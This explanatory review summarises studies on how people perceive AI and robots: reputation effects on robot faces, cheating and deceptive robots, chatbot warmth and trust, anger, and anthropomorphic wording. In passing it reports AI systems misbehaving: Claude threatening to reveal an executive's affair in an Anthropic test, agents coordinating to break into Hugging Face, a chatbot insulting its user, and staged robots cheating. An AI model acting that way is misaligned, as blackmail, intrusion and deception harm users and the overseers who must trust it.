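Corion and the Delta-Cray had done nothing wrong, but people may judge a machine differently once they think it has behaved badly, as many did after reading about Yuanbao's insults. In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) tested how far a bad reputation changes what people see. They showed 60 people portraits of 36 real humanoid robots, all with roughly neutral expressions, and asked them to rate each expression from very negative to very positive. Participants then heard a spoken story of about 18 seconds about each robot. A good robot taught social skills to people with autism, an ordinary one assembled orders at a warehouse, and a bad one reported children to the secret police. None of the stories was true of the robot pictured, and the researchers varied which kind of story each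 robot got.

Before the stories, the three groups of faces got similar ratings. Afterwards, ratings of the bad robots' faces fell by 0.64 points on the seven-point scale, although the pictures were the same. Ratings rose by 0.63 for good robots, such as one that helped people with autism, and by almost as much (0.51) for ordinary robots, such as one that packed boxes. The bad stories therefore set robots apart from the ordinary ones far more than the good stories did.

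Participants also trusted the bad robots far less than the ordinary ones, by 3.42 points. This was reasonable if they believed the stories, because a robot that informs on children is untrustworthy. But they were mistaken to see wickedness in the robot's face, because the face carried no information about what the robot had done.

In a second experiment, 30 people learned stories about 18 of the robots and then looked at the faces while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Between about 130 and 180 milliseconds after a face appeared, a response linked to face perception was stronger for robots with negative stories. This suggests that the stories affected how participants perceived the robots, and not only their considered ratings. Participants may have seen a negative expression, or the story may have made them process the robot more like a face and less like an object. A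 slightly later response, linked to fast emotional reactions, did not change. Earlier studies had found that it does change for human faces, but this experiment included none for a direct comparison.

*Friendly or hostile?*, published by Science of Intelligence, the research centre behind the study, says that participants saw robots as friendly or hostile. But participants rated the robots' expressions as positive or negative, and a face can look negative because it looks sad. Another question in the second experiment gives better evidence of hostility. Participants rated the robot's behaviour on a scale from mechanical (−50) to intentional (50). Robots with bad stories scored about 10 points higher than ordinary robots, while those with good stories did not clearly differ from ordinary ones. The robots with bad stories still scored near the middle of the scale, so participants were far from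 sure that these robots had meant any harm.

### Cheating on purpose

People also see more intent in a robot that cheats. At Yale in 2010, Short and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors with people, cheating against some of them, as Hart recalls in *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that those participants found the game less fair and tended to attribute more of a mental state to the robot than people who played it when it didn't cheat.

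Ullman and colleagues then compared a cheating robot with a cheating human. Their 179 participants watched videos of the board game Battleship, in which players try to sink ships they cannot see. One player, Kevin, was a man for some participants and a small humanoid robot for others. Kevin played honestly in one video, but in the other he moved a ship out of the line of fire and called the shot a miss.

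| Average rating out of 7 | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating badly damaged both players' reputations. It also made both seem to act more intentionally, but the rise was about half as large for the robot (0.38 against 0.79), and that difference could be due to chance. Only the robot seemed cleverer after cheating. Participants may have compared each player with what they expected of its kind, and so found moving a ship more impressive in a robot than in a man.

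Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, in *Exploring the Influence of Human-Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors*, call the increase in perceived intent marked, which overstates the Battleship result. They also review an experiment in which people attributed an obviously mechanical malfunction to a glitch but still explained a more human-like slip in terms of the robot's mind. Yuanbao's insult and a frozen screen could both be software faults, but only the insult looks like something a person would do deliberately. Esposito and colleagues found no study that compared a humanlike robot with a mechanical-looking one making the same error, so nobody knows how much the body contributes.

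### Harmful robots with less of a mind

If bad behaviour makes people see intent, it would seem to make them see more of a mind in general. Moral typecasting, a theory in psychology, predicts something like this, because it holds that people see anyone who does great good or great harm as an agent and so credit them with more ability to plan and act. Research on dehumanisation predicts the reverse, since people often see wrongdoers as lacking some human qualities.

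Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested the two predictions in three experiments about a robot and an elderly man.

In the first study, 125 people read about a caregiver robot that either attacked the man when he tripped or failed to support him. They rated the attacking robot lower on agency and consciousness than the one that failed to support him, and about the same on capacity to feel. In the second, 112 people saw a picture in which the robot raised a club, stretched out its arms to help or did nothing. Ratings of agency and consciousness did not differ clearly, but participants rated the helpful robot higher on capacity to feel (3.39 out of 7) than the attacker (2.67). In the third, 129 people watched an animation in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him as he fell. Participants rated attackers lower than helpers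 on all three measures, whether they were robots or humans.

Swiderska and Küster conclude that people dehumanise harmful robots much as they dehumanise harmful humans. Their results count strongly against the idea that malice makes people see more mind in a robot. It is less clear whether people see less mind in a malicious robot or more in a kind one. Only the picture experiment included an idle robot, which got the lowest rating for feeling (2.42), slightly below the attacker. The helpful robot stood out, and its expression may have looked like fear for the falling man. The third experiment compared attackers only with helpers, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

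The agency questions may also have affected the result. They covered planning and memory, but also understanding other people and knowing right from wrong. Someone who gives a violent robot a low score for knowing right from wrong may be condemning it while still believing it could plan the attack.

In the picture and animation experiments, participants credited the attackers with less mind than the helpers but rated the attacks as more intentional than the help (6.30 against 4.52 out of 7 in the animations). In the written version, they rated neither the attack nor the failure to help as very intentional. So people who say that a robot did something on purpose are not necessarily crediting it with a rich inner life, and may picture something that wants to hurt people but understands very little.

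That picture could mislead people about risk. A system that can plan and understand the people around it can do more damage than one that lashes out, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by coordinating. People who judge a machine less capable after it does something harmful are adjusting in the wrong direction. The cheating robot came across as cleverer, which suggests that people don't always do this. They may see intelligence more readily in cheating than in physical aggression.

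### What surveys can add

Large surveys show that these fears are common outside the laboratory, though most of the detailed figures are a few years old. Pauketat and colleagues report that in the 2021 AIMS survey, 51% of US adults thought AI might harm them personally and 65% thought it might harm future generations. These fears had grown by 2023, when 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of adults in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI.

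About a fifth of adults believed that sentient AI already existed. Even if all of them supported the second ban, about half of all adults supported it without holding that belief, so people can want a ban without seeing a mind in today's systems. They also need not be afraid of AI. Some may want a ban to prevent machines from suffering, since 38% of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI.

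In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analysed 2,401 responses from the 2021 and 2023 surveys. They found that how much mind people saw in AI was associated with all six of the forecasts they studied, such as whether people would exploit sentient AI for its labour. They also cite earlier work in which people who felt a strong threat to human identity saw more mind in AI. Seeing a mind in a machine may make people feel less special, or people who already feel threatened may be quicker to notice how machines resemble them. A taste for science fiction could also make people more likely both to see minds in machines and to feel threatened by them.

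The correlation between fear and policy views is stronger. In the four Corion experiments, people who saw more harm in AI were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Some of this correlation may come from the question format, since people who tend to agree with statements would score high on both sets of questions.

Corion's autonomy raised perceived harm without clearly raising support for bans, but any effect on support may have been too small for the experiments to detect. In the first experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the correlation between perceived harm and support for bans was 0.51. If that whole correlation exists because fear of harm makes people want bans, support should have risen by about 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, which is close to that but too small to distinguish from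 chance with 254 participants. Detecting a rise of 0.14 four times out of five would take about 1,600 participants. In the fourth experiment, the expected rise was only about 0.06, too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 participants.

The experiments therefore do not establish whether frightening people about AI makes them want to restrict it. A campaigner who described AI as a creature with a will of its own to win support for a ban would be relying on a correlation. The description might raise fear slightly but barely change anyone's view of the law. If it made the creature sound friendly, it could even make AI seem safer.

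## How displayed warmth and anger change trust and perceived risk

A friendly description can make AI seem safer, and a friendly manner might do the same. Companies control their chatbots' manner, so this would be an easy way to reassure people. The usual explanation is that a name, a face or a warm tone makes a chatbot seem more human, which leads people to trust it more and therefore to see less risk in following its advice. Researchers have tested each step of this explanation, and it is weaker than it sounds. Most of them asked about the risk of acting on one recommendation, which is narrower than the perceived threat from AI as a whole.

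### A financial adviser called David

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested how a chatbot's human-like features affect perceived risk. They recruited 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot how to invest their savings and got a specific recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of the chatbot, which had either a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, went by either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a procedural style.

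Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how human-like the chatbot seemed, how risky it would be to follow its recommendation, and how much cognitive and affective trust they had in it. Cognitive trust is confidence in an adviser's competence and reliability, and is close to mere reliance. Affective trust is a sense of the adviser's warmth and goodwill.

Reani and colleagues analysed the answers with a moderated mediation model. The mediator, the factor through which one thing affects another, was trust. The moderator, a factor that makes a link stronger or weaker, was how much participants said they knew about finance.

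Participants who rated the chatbot one point more human-like tended to rate their cognitive trust 0.22 points higher, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with rating the investment's risk 0.32 points lower. Through cognitive trust, then, an extra point of human-likeness went with about 0.07 points less perceived risk (0.22 × 0.32). Affective trust rose faster with human-likeness (0.40 points per point), but it didn't make the investment look safer, and in some of the analyses it went with slightly more perceived risk.

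Human-likeness also had a direct link to perceived risk, separate from its link through trust and in the opposite direction. This direct link was stronger among people who said they knew a lot about finance. The table shows how perceived risk changed with each extra point of human-likeness, for people one standard deviation below and above the average on self-rated financial knowledge.

| Self-rated knowledge | Through cognitive trust | Directly | Sum |
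|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| High | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The direct estimate for people with little knowledge could easily be zero, and including affective trust would raise both sums slightly. Among novices, a more human-like chatbot was associated with about the same perceived risk or a little less, while among people who considered themselves knowledgeable it was associated with more. (The paper's abstract calls the indirect effect for the knowledgeable group positive, but the estimate in its results is −0.06.) Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk through trust. That describes the path through cognitive trust, but across all participants, perceived risk was slightly higher, by 0.08 points, for each additional point in how human-like they found the chatbot.

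These links are also only correlations. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's design but could not assign how human it seemed to each person. Someone who tends to give high ratings, or who liked the recommendation, might score the chatbot high on both human-likeness and trust without either causing the other.

The design itself had a modest effect on human-likeness scores, with the fully human-like version scoring 0.57 points higher than the fully machine-like one (*d* = 0.35). The friendly writing style contributed most to this difference, the photo contributed a little, and the name "David" contributed nothing. Neither kind of trust differed clearly between the eight versions.

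That last result is consistent with the chain, which predicts a very small effect. If a point of human-likeness causes 0.22 points of cognitive trust, the full human-like design should raise cognitive trust by 0.57 × 0.22, or about 0.13 points, too little to detect reliably with some 157 people per version. Through cognitive trust, the design should then change perceived risk by 0.13 × −0.32, a drop of about 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. So even if every link is causal, replacing bot#156 with the friendly David would hardly change how risky the investment looks.

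Other designs may have larger effects. Reani and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people who saw a language model as more human-like also rated its information as more accurate and the consequences of possible misinformation as less risky. They also cite a banking experiment that changed only the agent's appearance and found that perceived risk followed an uncanny valley pattern instead of falling steadily as the agent looked more human.

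### Trust in six countries

The results of an American study of financial advice might not apply elsewhere. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers all worked at Google at the time. Participants chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, mostly about everyday subjects such as food, and knew it was an AI.

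The researchers varied the chatbot's style and appearance, and its social behaviour. In the human-like version, it had a human emoji and a name (Alex in English), wrote informally and replied at an uneven speed, as people do. Its social behaviour was either factual or included empathy, warmth and questions meant to build a relationship.

The version with both sets of human-like features scored 0.39 points higher on human-likeness than the version with neither, on a five-point scale. It did not seem more intelligent, competent or conscious.

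To measure trust, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot and then had them play a game for a bonus. Each participant got 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever it received, and the AI decided how much to give back. Participants should therefore send more if they trusted the AI to return a fair share.

On average, participants sent the most human-like chatbot almost exactly as much as the least human-like one (*d* = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.12, so any average effect was small. Stated trust did not clearly rise either. But they sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot (*d* = 0.25), perhaps partly because it wrote more and asked more questions.

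These averages hide differences between countries:

- In Brazil, the human-like design made the chatbot seem more human. Participants also said they trusted it more, were keener to use it again and were more inclined to see it as a friend.
- In Japan, a human-like style without the extra warmth lowered stated trust, and participants were less keen to use the chatbot again or to see it as a friend.
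- In Germany and the United States, the full human-like design made the chatbot seem more human, while in Egypt and India it had no clear effect even on that.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may be more alert to inauthentic machines because human-like ones are familiar to them, but this is a guess made after seeing the results. The full design did not clearly make the chatbot seem more human in Japan, so the drop in trust may have had another cause, such as a dislike of overly casual language. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.4. The researchers call the comparisons exploratory, and the results don't establish that Brazilians trust friendly machines while Japanese people don't.

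The game may also have made it hard for warmth to increase trust, because the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points. That is close to telling them it had no goodwill towards them, and a pleasant chat about cooking gave them little reason to ignore it. Another explanation, from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, is that people trust a system when they think it is competent and shares their aims, and the human-like design changed neither belief. This fits the financial study, where only trust in the chatbot's competence was associated with lower perceived risk.

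### Human-like robots and perceived safety

There is more evidence on robots because researchers have been giving them faces and voices for much longer. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 187 effect sizes from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. According to TU Berlin's *Friend or Tool?* (2021), human-like features on average improved people's perceptions of robots and their attitudes, feelings and behaviour towards them. The benefits were most consistent for social robots, such as those used in care and education.

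The researchers found no evidence that these features made robots seem safer or improved how well people and robots performed joint tasks. A robot could therefore seem more likeable and intelligent without seeming less dangerous.

The features worked best when they were useful for the task. A worker can tell what a robot will do next if its eyes turn towards the part it is about to pick up, but not if its eyes are painted on. Roesler adds that a human-like appearance can lower trust in an industrial robot by hiding the fact that it is a tool.

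### A slot machine with a face

An average close to zero can also mean that a human-like appearance reassures some people and worries others. Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, found this pattern with things much simpler than a chatbot. They argued that people who see an object as human expect it to treat them as other people do. People used to getting their way should therefore expect to get it from the object too, while those used to losing out should expect to lose.

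In one experiment, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or somebody had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine. Half saw three small red bars on it, arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and the other half saw the bars joined in a strip along the top. In another experiment, 84 students did the same writing task and then read about skin cancer. One version gave the facts in ordinary terms, and the other described skin cancers as a crime family whose members attack people and range from petty thieves to killers.

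| Average perceived risk | Powerless, plain | Powerless, human-like | Powerful, plain | Powerful, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine (out of 7) | 4.81 | 5.41 | 5.02 | 4.53 |
| Skin cancer (out of 9) | 6.59 | 7.45 | 7.00 | 6.08 |

Students who had remembered being powerless saw more risk in the human-like version, and those who had remembered being powerful saw less. Feelings of control seem to explain much of this difference. Students who felt powerful thought they could resist or fight off the criminal cancer better than the ordinary one (4.56 against 3.71 out of 7), while those who felt powerless thought the opposite (3.75 against 4.37). The odds of winning and the danger of cancer were the same for everyone, so remembering power or powerlessness was no reason to change either estimate.

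Kim and McGill found that the face raised perceived risk by 0.60 points for powerless participants and lowered it by 0.49 points for powerful ones. These changes average out to a rise of about 0.06 points, so the researchers would have found almost no effect if they had ignored power. For skin cancer, the changes also nearly cancel out.

The groups were small, with about 15 students each in the slot machine experiment and 21 in the skin cancer experiment. The overall pattern was statistically significant in both experiments, but only one of the four separate comparisons between a plain and a human-like version was significant, the one for powerless students and the slot machine. The idea is worth testing on AI, but this evidence is too weak to assume that it holds there.

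For AI, the idea predicts that the same human-like system will seem riskier to people who feel powerless than to people who feel in charge. A warehouse worker might find an AI manager called Emma, who sets his shifts, more alarming than a nameless scheduling program. The executive who bought the system might find Emma less alarming than the nameless program, because she seems like another subordinate. If so, the people who decide whether to install a human-like system would tend to underestimate how threatening it seems to the people it manages.

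A chatbot also differs from a slot machine in that people can influence it by talking to it, so the executive's sense of control may be partly correct. But that sense would come from managing people, who usually have jobs and reputations to lose, and it could be badly wrong with an AI agent that misunderstands an instruction.

Uysal, Bezençon and Alavi (2020), in *Facing Alexa, the powerful lower their guard*, tested part of this prediction by surveying 396 owners of home assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Among people with a strong general sense of power, those who saw their assistant as more human-like worried less about privacy. The reverse was true of people with a weak sense of power. People who worried less about privacy also said they used the assistant more.

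This finding matches the slot machine result, but it comes from a survey, so the influence could run the other way. People who aren't worried about privacy may feel freer to treat Alexa as a member of the household. Feeling superior to Alexa is also an odd reason to feel in control of your privacy, because Amazon decides what happens to the recordings. Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would make some people feel powerful and others powerless, give them a more or less human-like AI system, and ask how dangerous they think it is.

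### An angry assistant

Experiments on warmth far outnumber experiments on anger, probably because few companies want to sell an angry chatbot. In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 147 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom to guerrillas who would use the money for more violence. Participants made a choice and said how certain they were. An AI assistant then argued against their choice, and they answered again.

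The assistant gave every participant the same arguments, without emotional language. The speech balloons around the text were animated to look angry for some participants and sad for others, and had no emotional animation for the rest.

After the assistant's argument, participants shifted away from their original choice on a certainty scale from −3 to 3. The average shift was 0.81 points when the balloons looked angry, 0.45 when they looked sad and 0.34 with no animation. Between 9% and 18% of participants changed their decision, depending on the dilemma.

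Stated trust in the assistant hardly differed between the groups. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that anger needn't make a "bad AI", but each group had fewer than 50 people. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so anger could have moderately reduced trust undetected. It is safer to conclude that the angry balloons made people less sure of their choice without clearly increasing their trust in the assistant. If so, a system's displayed emotion can influence people through something other than trust.

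The emotion may not have caused the result. Participants barely saw the angry balloons as angry, rating them 0.34 on a scale from −3 to 3, although they rated the plain ones much lower (−1.11). The sad balloons moved too, so movement alone can't explain the result. But the angry movement may have drawn more attention and made people read the argument more carefully.

Participants were poor judges of how much the assistant influenced them. Men said the angry assistant had influenced their moral thinking more than the sad one, while women reported more influence from the sad assistant than from the plain one. Yet the angry assistant changed men's and women's certainty by about the same amount.

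This anger also differed from Yuanbao's because it was directed at guerrillas and other wrongdoers in the dilemmas, whereas Yuanbao insulted its own user. People would probably react less calmly to an assistant that was angry with them. Zhang and colleagues did not ask how dangerous the assistant seemed, so their experiment does not show whether displayed anger raises perceived threat.

### Betrayed by two lamps

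An AI system can also lose people's trust by appearing friendly and then letting them down. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel had 48 people play a card game with two small robots that looked like desk lamps and could not speak. Players bet chocolate coins on which of three shuffled cards was the ace. A "Dealer" robot played against them, while an "Advisor" robot pressed a button to show which card it recommended and bobbed cheerfully when the player won.

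The Advisor was right nine times in a row. In the tenth round, which was double or nothing, it gave half the players the wrong card, and they lost everything they had won. The two robots then turned towards each other and celebrated. For the other players, the Advisor was right again.

In interviews, 16 of the 24 players who got the wrong tip said that the robots had worked together to deceive them, and only two called the tip a mistake. One player said that the Advisor "kind of back-stabbed me". These players also rated the Advisor as less warm and less competent than the other players did. By contrast, the robot that cheated at Battleship seemed cleverer afterwards, perhaps because the people rating it only watched it cheat someone else.

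The players who got the wrong tip were also more negative about robots in general. The differences on the three parts of the questionnaire are large for one round of a card game, with *d* working out at about 1.1 for interacting with robots, 1.0 for their influence on society and 0.6 for robots with emotions.

Some of the difference may come from the comparison group, who had just won every coin with a robot's help. All but one of the players in that group who talked about robots in general were positive about them, and some said the game had increased their trust. The players who got the wrong tip had also lost their winnings and watched two robots celebrate, so the tip alone may not have caused their reaction. It would be useful to compare them with players who got a wrong tip from an Advisor that then looked disappointed. Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured attitudes straight after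 the game and say the effect may be temporary.

The players were right that they had been set up, but by the researchers, who operated the robots from outside the room. Their suspicion of the Advisor was also reasonable, since it had been right nine times and wrong when it mattered most, which is how a confidence trick works. Extending that suspicion to all robots is harder to justify. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, that is good evidence about other copies of the same model, weaker evidence about models from other companies, and very little evidence about robot vacuum cleaners.

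### What people say and what they do

Players in the card game said afterwards that they distrusted robots, but nearly all of them had followed the Advisor's recommendations during the game. Only one player in each group tested its advice by choosing differently. After the game, the researchers measured only what players said, so we don't know whether the angry players would refuse a robot's advice the following week. Most research on warmth and anger has the same limitation.

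| Research | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reani and colleagues | Trust, and the risk of following the advice | Not measured |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Trust, and wish to use the chatbot again | Points sent to the AI, messages written |
| Kim and McGill | Risk, control and willingness to play | Not measured |
| Uysal and colleagues | Privacy concerns and frequency of use | Not measured |
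| Zhang and colleagues | Trust and certainty | Choices in imaginary dilemmas |
| Heimann Saadon and colleagues | Attitudes to the Advisor and to robots | Bets during the game only |

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared a human partner with a machine that performed equally well. People rated the machines as less competent and less likeable. But there was strong evidence that they trusted the machine about as much as the human when they had to take a risk or rely on their partner. Stated trust did not differ significantly either, but the results varied too much between studies to confirm that it was the same.

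This may help explain why a human-like manner had so little effect in the trust game. If people rely on a real human no more than on an equally good machine, making the machine seem more human can do little to increase their reliance on it.

The worry about friendly systems is that people will overtrust them, or rely on them more than their performance justifies. High trust alone doesn't show overtrust, since a good system deserves high trust. Suppose a financial chatbot gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. When its manner is plain, customers follow 60% of each kind. When its manner is warm, they follow 70% of each, because warmth makes them more willing to act but doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. They now follow 8 more good recommendations and 2 more bad ones. If each good one earns £100, the warmth leaves them £600 better off when each bad one loses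 £100, but £200 worse off when each bad one loses £500.

The financial study and the six-country experiment could not measure overtrust, because neither varied whether the AI system's answers were right. Reani and colleagues cite one study in which people followed AI advice that contradicted other information or their own judgement, and another in which people found medical answers from AI more trustworthy than answers from doctors, even when the AI was wrong. These studies show that people can trust AI too much, but not that warmth is the cause, since fluent and confident writing could have the same effect without it.

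Conversations outside the laboratory could show how often people rely on AI in ways that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead users to believe something false about the world, adopt values that weren't really their own, or act against the values they had. This is a broader problem than overtrust, and the researchers looked for potential harm, not confirmed harm. A company could test the effect of warmth by randomly giving some users a warmer version of the same chatbot and comparing how often each group acted on its wrong answers.

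## Whether human-like descriptions of AI change opinions about it

Journalists, researchers and politicians often say that an AI system "thinks", "understands" or "decides". Critics say that this language makes people hope for too much from AI or fear it too much. The few researchers who have tested this claim have mostly found little or no effect.

### The criticism and its assumption

In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) treats human-like language as part of the hype about AI. One of her examples is a 2018 New York Times article that described the game-playing program AlphaZero as "wiser, knowing what to think about and what to ignore". She argues that such language misrepresents what AI systems can do and can lead to "overblown fears and hopes".

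Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020), in another paper called *Anthropomorphism in AI*, examine AI researchers' own language, such as artificial "neurons" and "synapses". A colleague's post on The Ethics Blog (2020) explains their worry that these terms carry exaggerated hopes because they make computers sound as if they already worked like brains. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* raises the legal concern that a policy saying "AI makes a decision" can hide the people who chose the training data and decided to act on the output.

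Most of this criticism assumes that readers take the words fairly literally, so that reading "the model thinks" leads to different opinions than reading "the model processes". It might not, since people say that a car refuses to start without believing that it has intentions. Part of Placani's argument doesn't need this assumption and can't be tested with an opinion survey. She says that human-like language distorts how people reach a moral judgement, though not necessarily the judgement itself.

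### The same articles in two versions

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that human-like descriptions of AI change people's opinions about it. They surveyed 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science about AI, before and after each person read three articles totalling seven or eight pages. The articles came from real sources, such as MIT Technology Review and company websites, and covered either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon.

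The researchers edited each article into a human-like version and a plain version with the same facts. In the plain version, they replaced verbs associated with humans and presented the AI as a tool. For example, "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". The human-like version of one article reads "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version reads "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them". The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, so the remaining participants had read fairly carefully.

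The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers such as doctors and teachers, the value of safety testing, and whether AI is good for society. The table shows how average answers changed on three of these topics, in points on five-point scales. The figures combine results for the articles on both technologies.

| Topic | Change after human-like text | Change after plain text | Bayes factor for no difference |
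|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | 7.1 |
| Safety testing works | +0.17 | +0.20 | 8.0 |
| AI is good for society | +0.12 | +0.09 | 8.2 |

The large falls in the top row come from a change in the statements, not in participants' opinions. Before the reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones that fewer people agree with, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Both groups answered the same questions, so they can be compared fairly, and they barely differed.

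### How a Bayes factor can support "no effect"

A significance test can fail to find an effect because the study was too small. A Bayes factor can distinguish that case from real evidence that there is no effect, because it compares how well two hypotheses predicted the results. Hou and colleagues compared the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference with the hypothesis that it makes some difference. For the second, they had to specify how big the difference would be, and they assumed that effects would typically be about an eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale.

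A difference of 0.03 points would be rather surprising if wording typically moved answers by half a point, but expected if wording had no effect. The Bayes factor compares these two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the results under one by their probability under the other. For the question about society, the results were 8.2 times as likely if wording made no difference. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give "no difference" a probability of 8.2 / 9.2, or about 89%.

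By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence of no difference (Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2). The exception, on whether AI will equal human teachers, was inconclusive at 1.8.

These values depend on the half-point assumption. A critic who expected effects half that size would also have predicted small differences, so finding them would be weaker evidence against that critic. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology separately, using the smaller expected effect. The number of measures with at least moderate evidence of no difference fell from seven to two for the articles on language models, and from ten to three for those on recommendation systems. Nearly all the other measures were inconclusive, and none clearly supported an effect.

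The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect but weak evidence against a small one. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out effects larger than about 0.15 points on the question about society.

### A warning that did change opinions

Another 97 participants read an explicit warning that combined excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and a report of an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Afterwards, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower and the value of safety testing 0.32 points lower. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were 147,324 and about 37, respectively.

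The warning's effect shows that one reading session can change answers to these questions. If the warning had also had no effect, we could conclude little from the lack of an effect from wording.

The warning had no clear effect on fear of losing control, but the change of statements may have hidden one. Scores fell by only 0.14 points in the warning group, compared with about 0.35 among people who read the neutral articles on language models. This suggests the warning made people more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, although Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison.

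The researchers conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their evidence is consistent with this, but it doesn't fully separate the two because they didn't vary the warning's wording. The blackmail story describes an AI system acting like a person with a plan, and people might have found it less frightening if it had described the system's "outputs" instead. The obvious next step is to test the same warning with both kinds of wording.

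Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. Those who read the warning used more human-like language the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

### Wording and blame

Linguists have particular reason to expect wording to matter. In one experiment, people who read that a woman "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth blamed her more than people who read that "the candle toppled". Both groups read about the same event, but only the first wording described it as something she did.

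Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe that experiment and apply the idea to AI. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice on treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version used a passive sentence, in which the recommendation was "generated" by Dr. A.I., and presented Dr. A.I. as the company's product. Students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

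On average, students blamed the AI about equally whether the story presented it as acting (50) or as a tool (49). Petersen and Almor think these averages hide the effect, partly because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100. In a model that accounted for experience with AI, students with little experience blamed the AI more when the story presented it as acting (*p* = 0.032), while those with more experience did not. Half the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, so those with "more" experience did not necessarily have much.

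In the model, presenting the AI as acting also reduced blame for the company, and Petersen and Almor warn that such language could help companies avoid accountability. This result would support the concern Brookings raises. But in the simple averages, the company received slightly more blame when the AI was presented as acting (72) than when it was presented as a tool (69). Because the direction of the effect depends on the method of analysis, a larger study is needed before anyone relies on it.

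Petersen's dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), reports that human-like wording made people hold the AI more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Petersen considers the risk greatest for readers who already hold anthropomorphic beliefs. In the Dr. A.I. experiment, however, a questionnaire on people's general tendency to anthropomorphise did not help predict whom they blamed.

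### Wording and trust

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI products, such as two legal advisers or two drones. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had a human-like description and the other had a plain one. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants picked the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is too close to half to show any overall preference.

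The type of product seemed to matter more. In the first of two studies, human-like wording made recommendation systems and personal assistants more attractive (57% and 56%) and drones less so (43%). The second study used different kinds of human-like wording for the same products. The preference for such wording persisted for assistants (56%) and weakened for recommendation systems (54%), while the preference against it for drones disappeared. With so many comparisons, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

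Participants' comments suggest that many were thinking about something else. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Others distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage if it failed. A forced choice can show which product people prefer, but not whether they would trust either.

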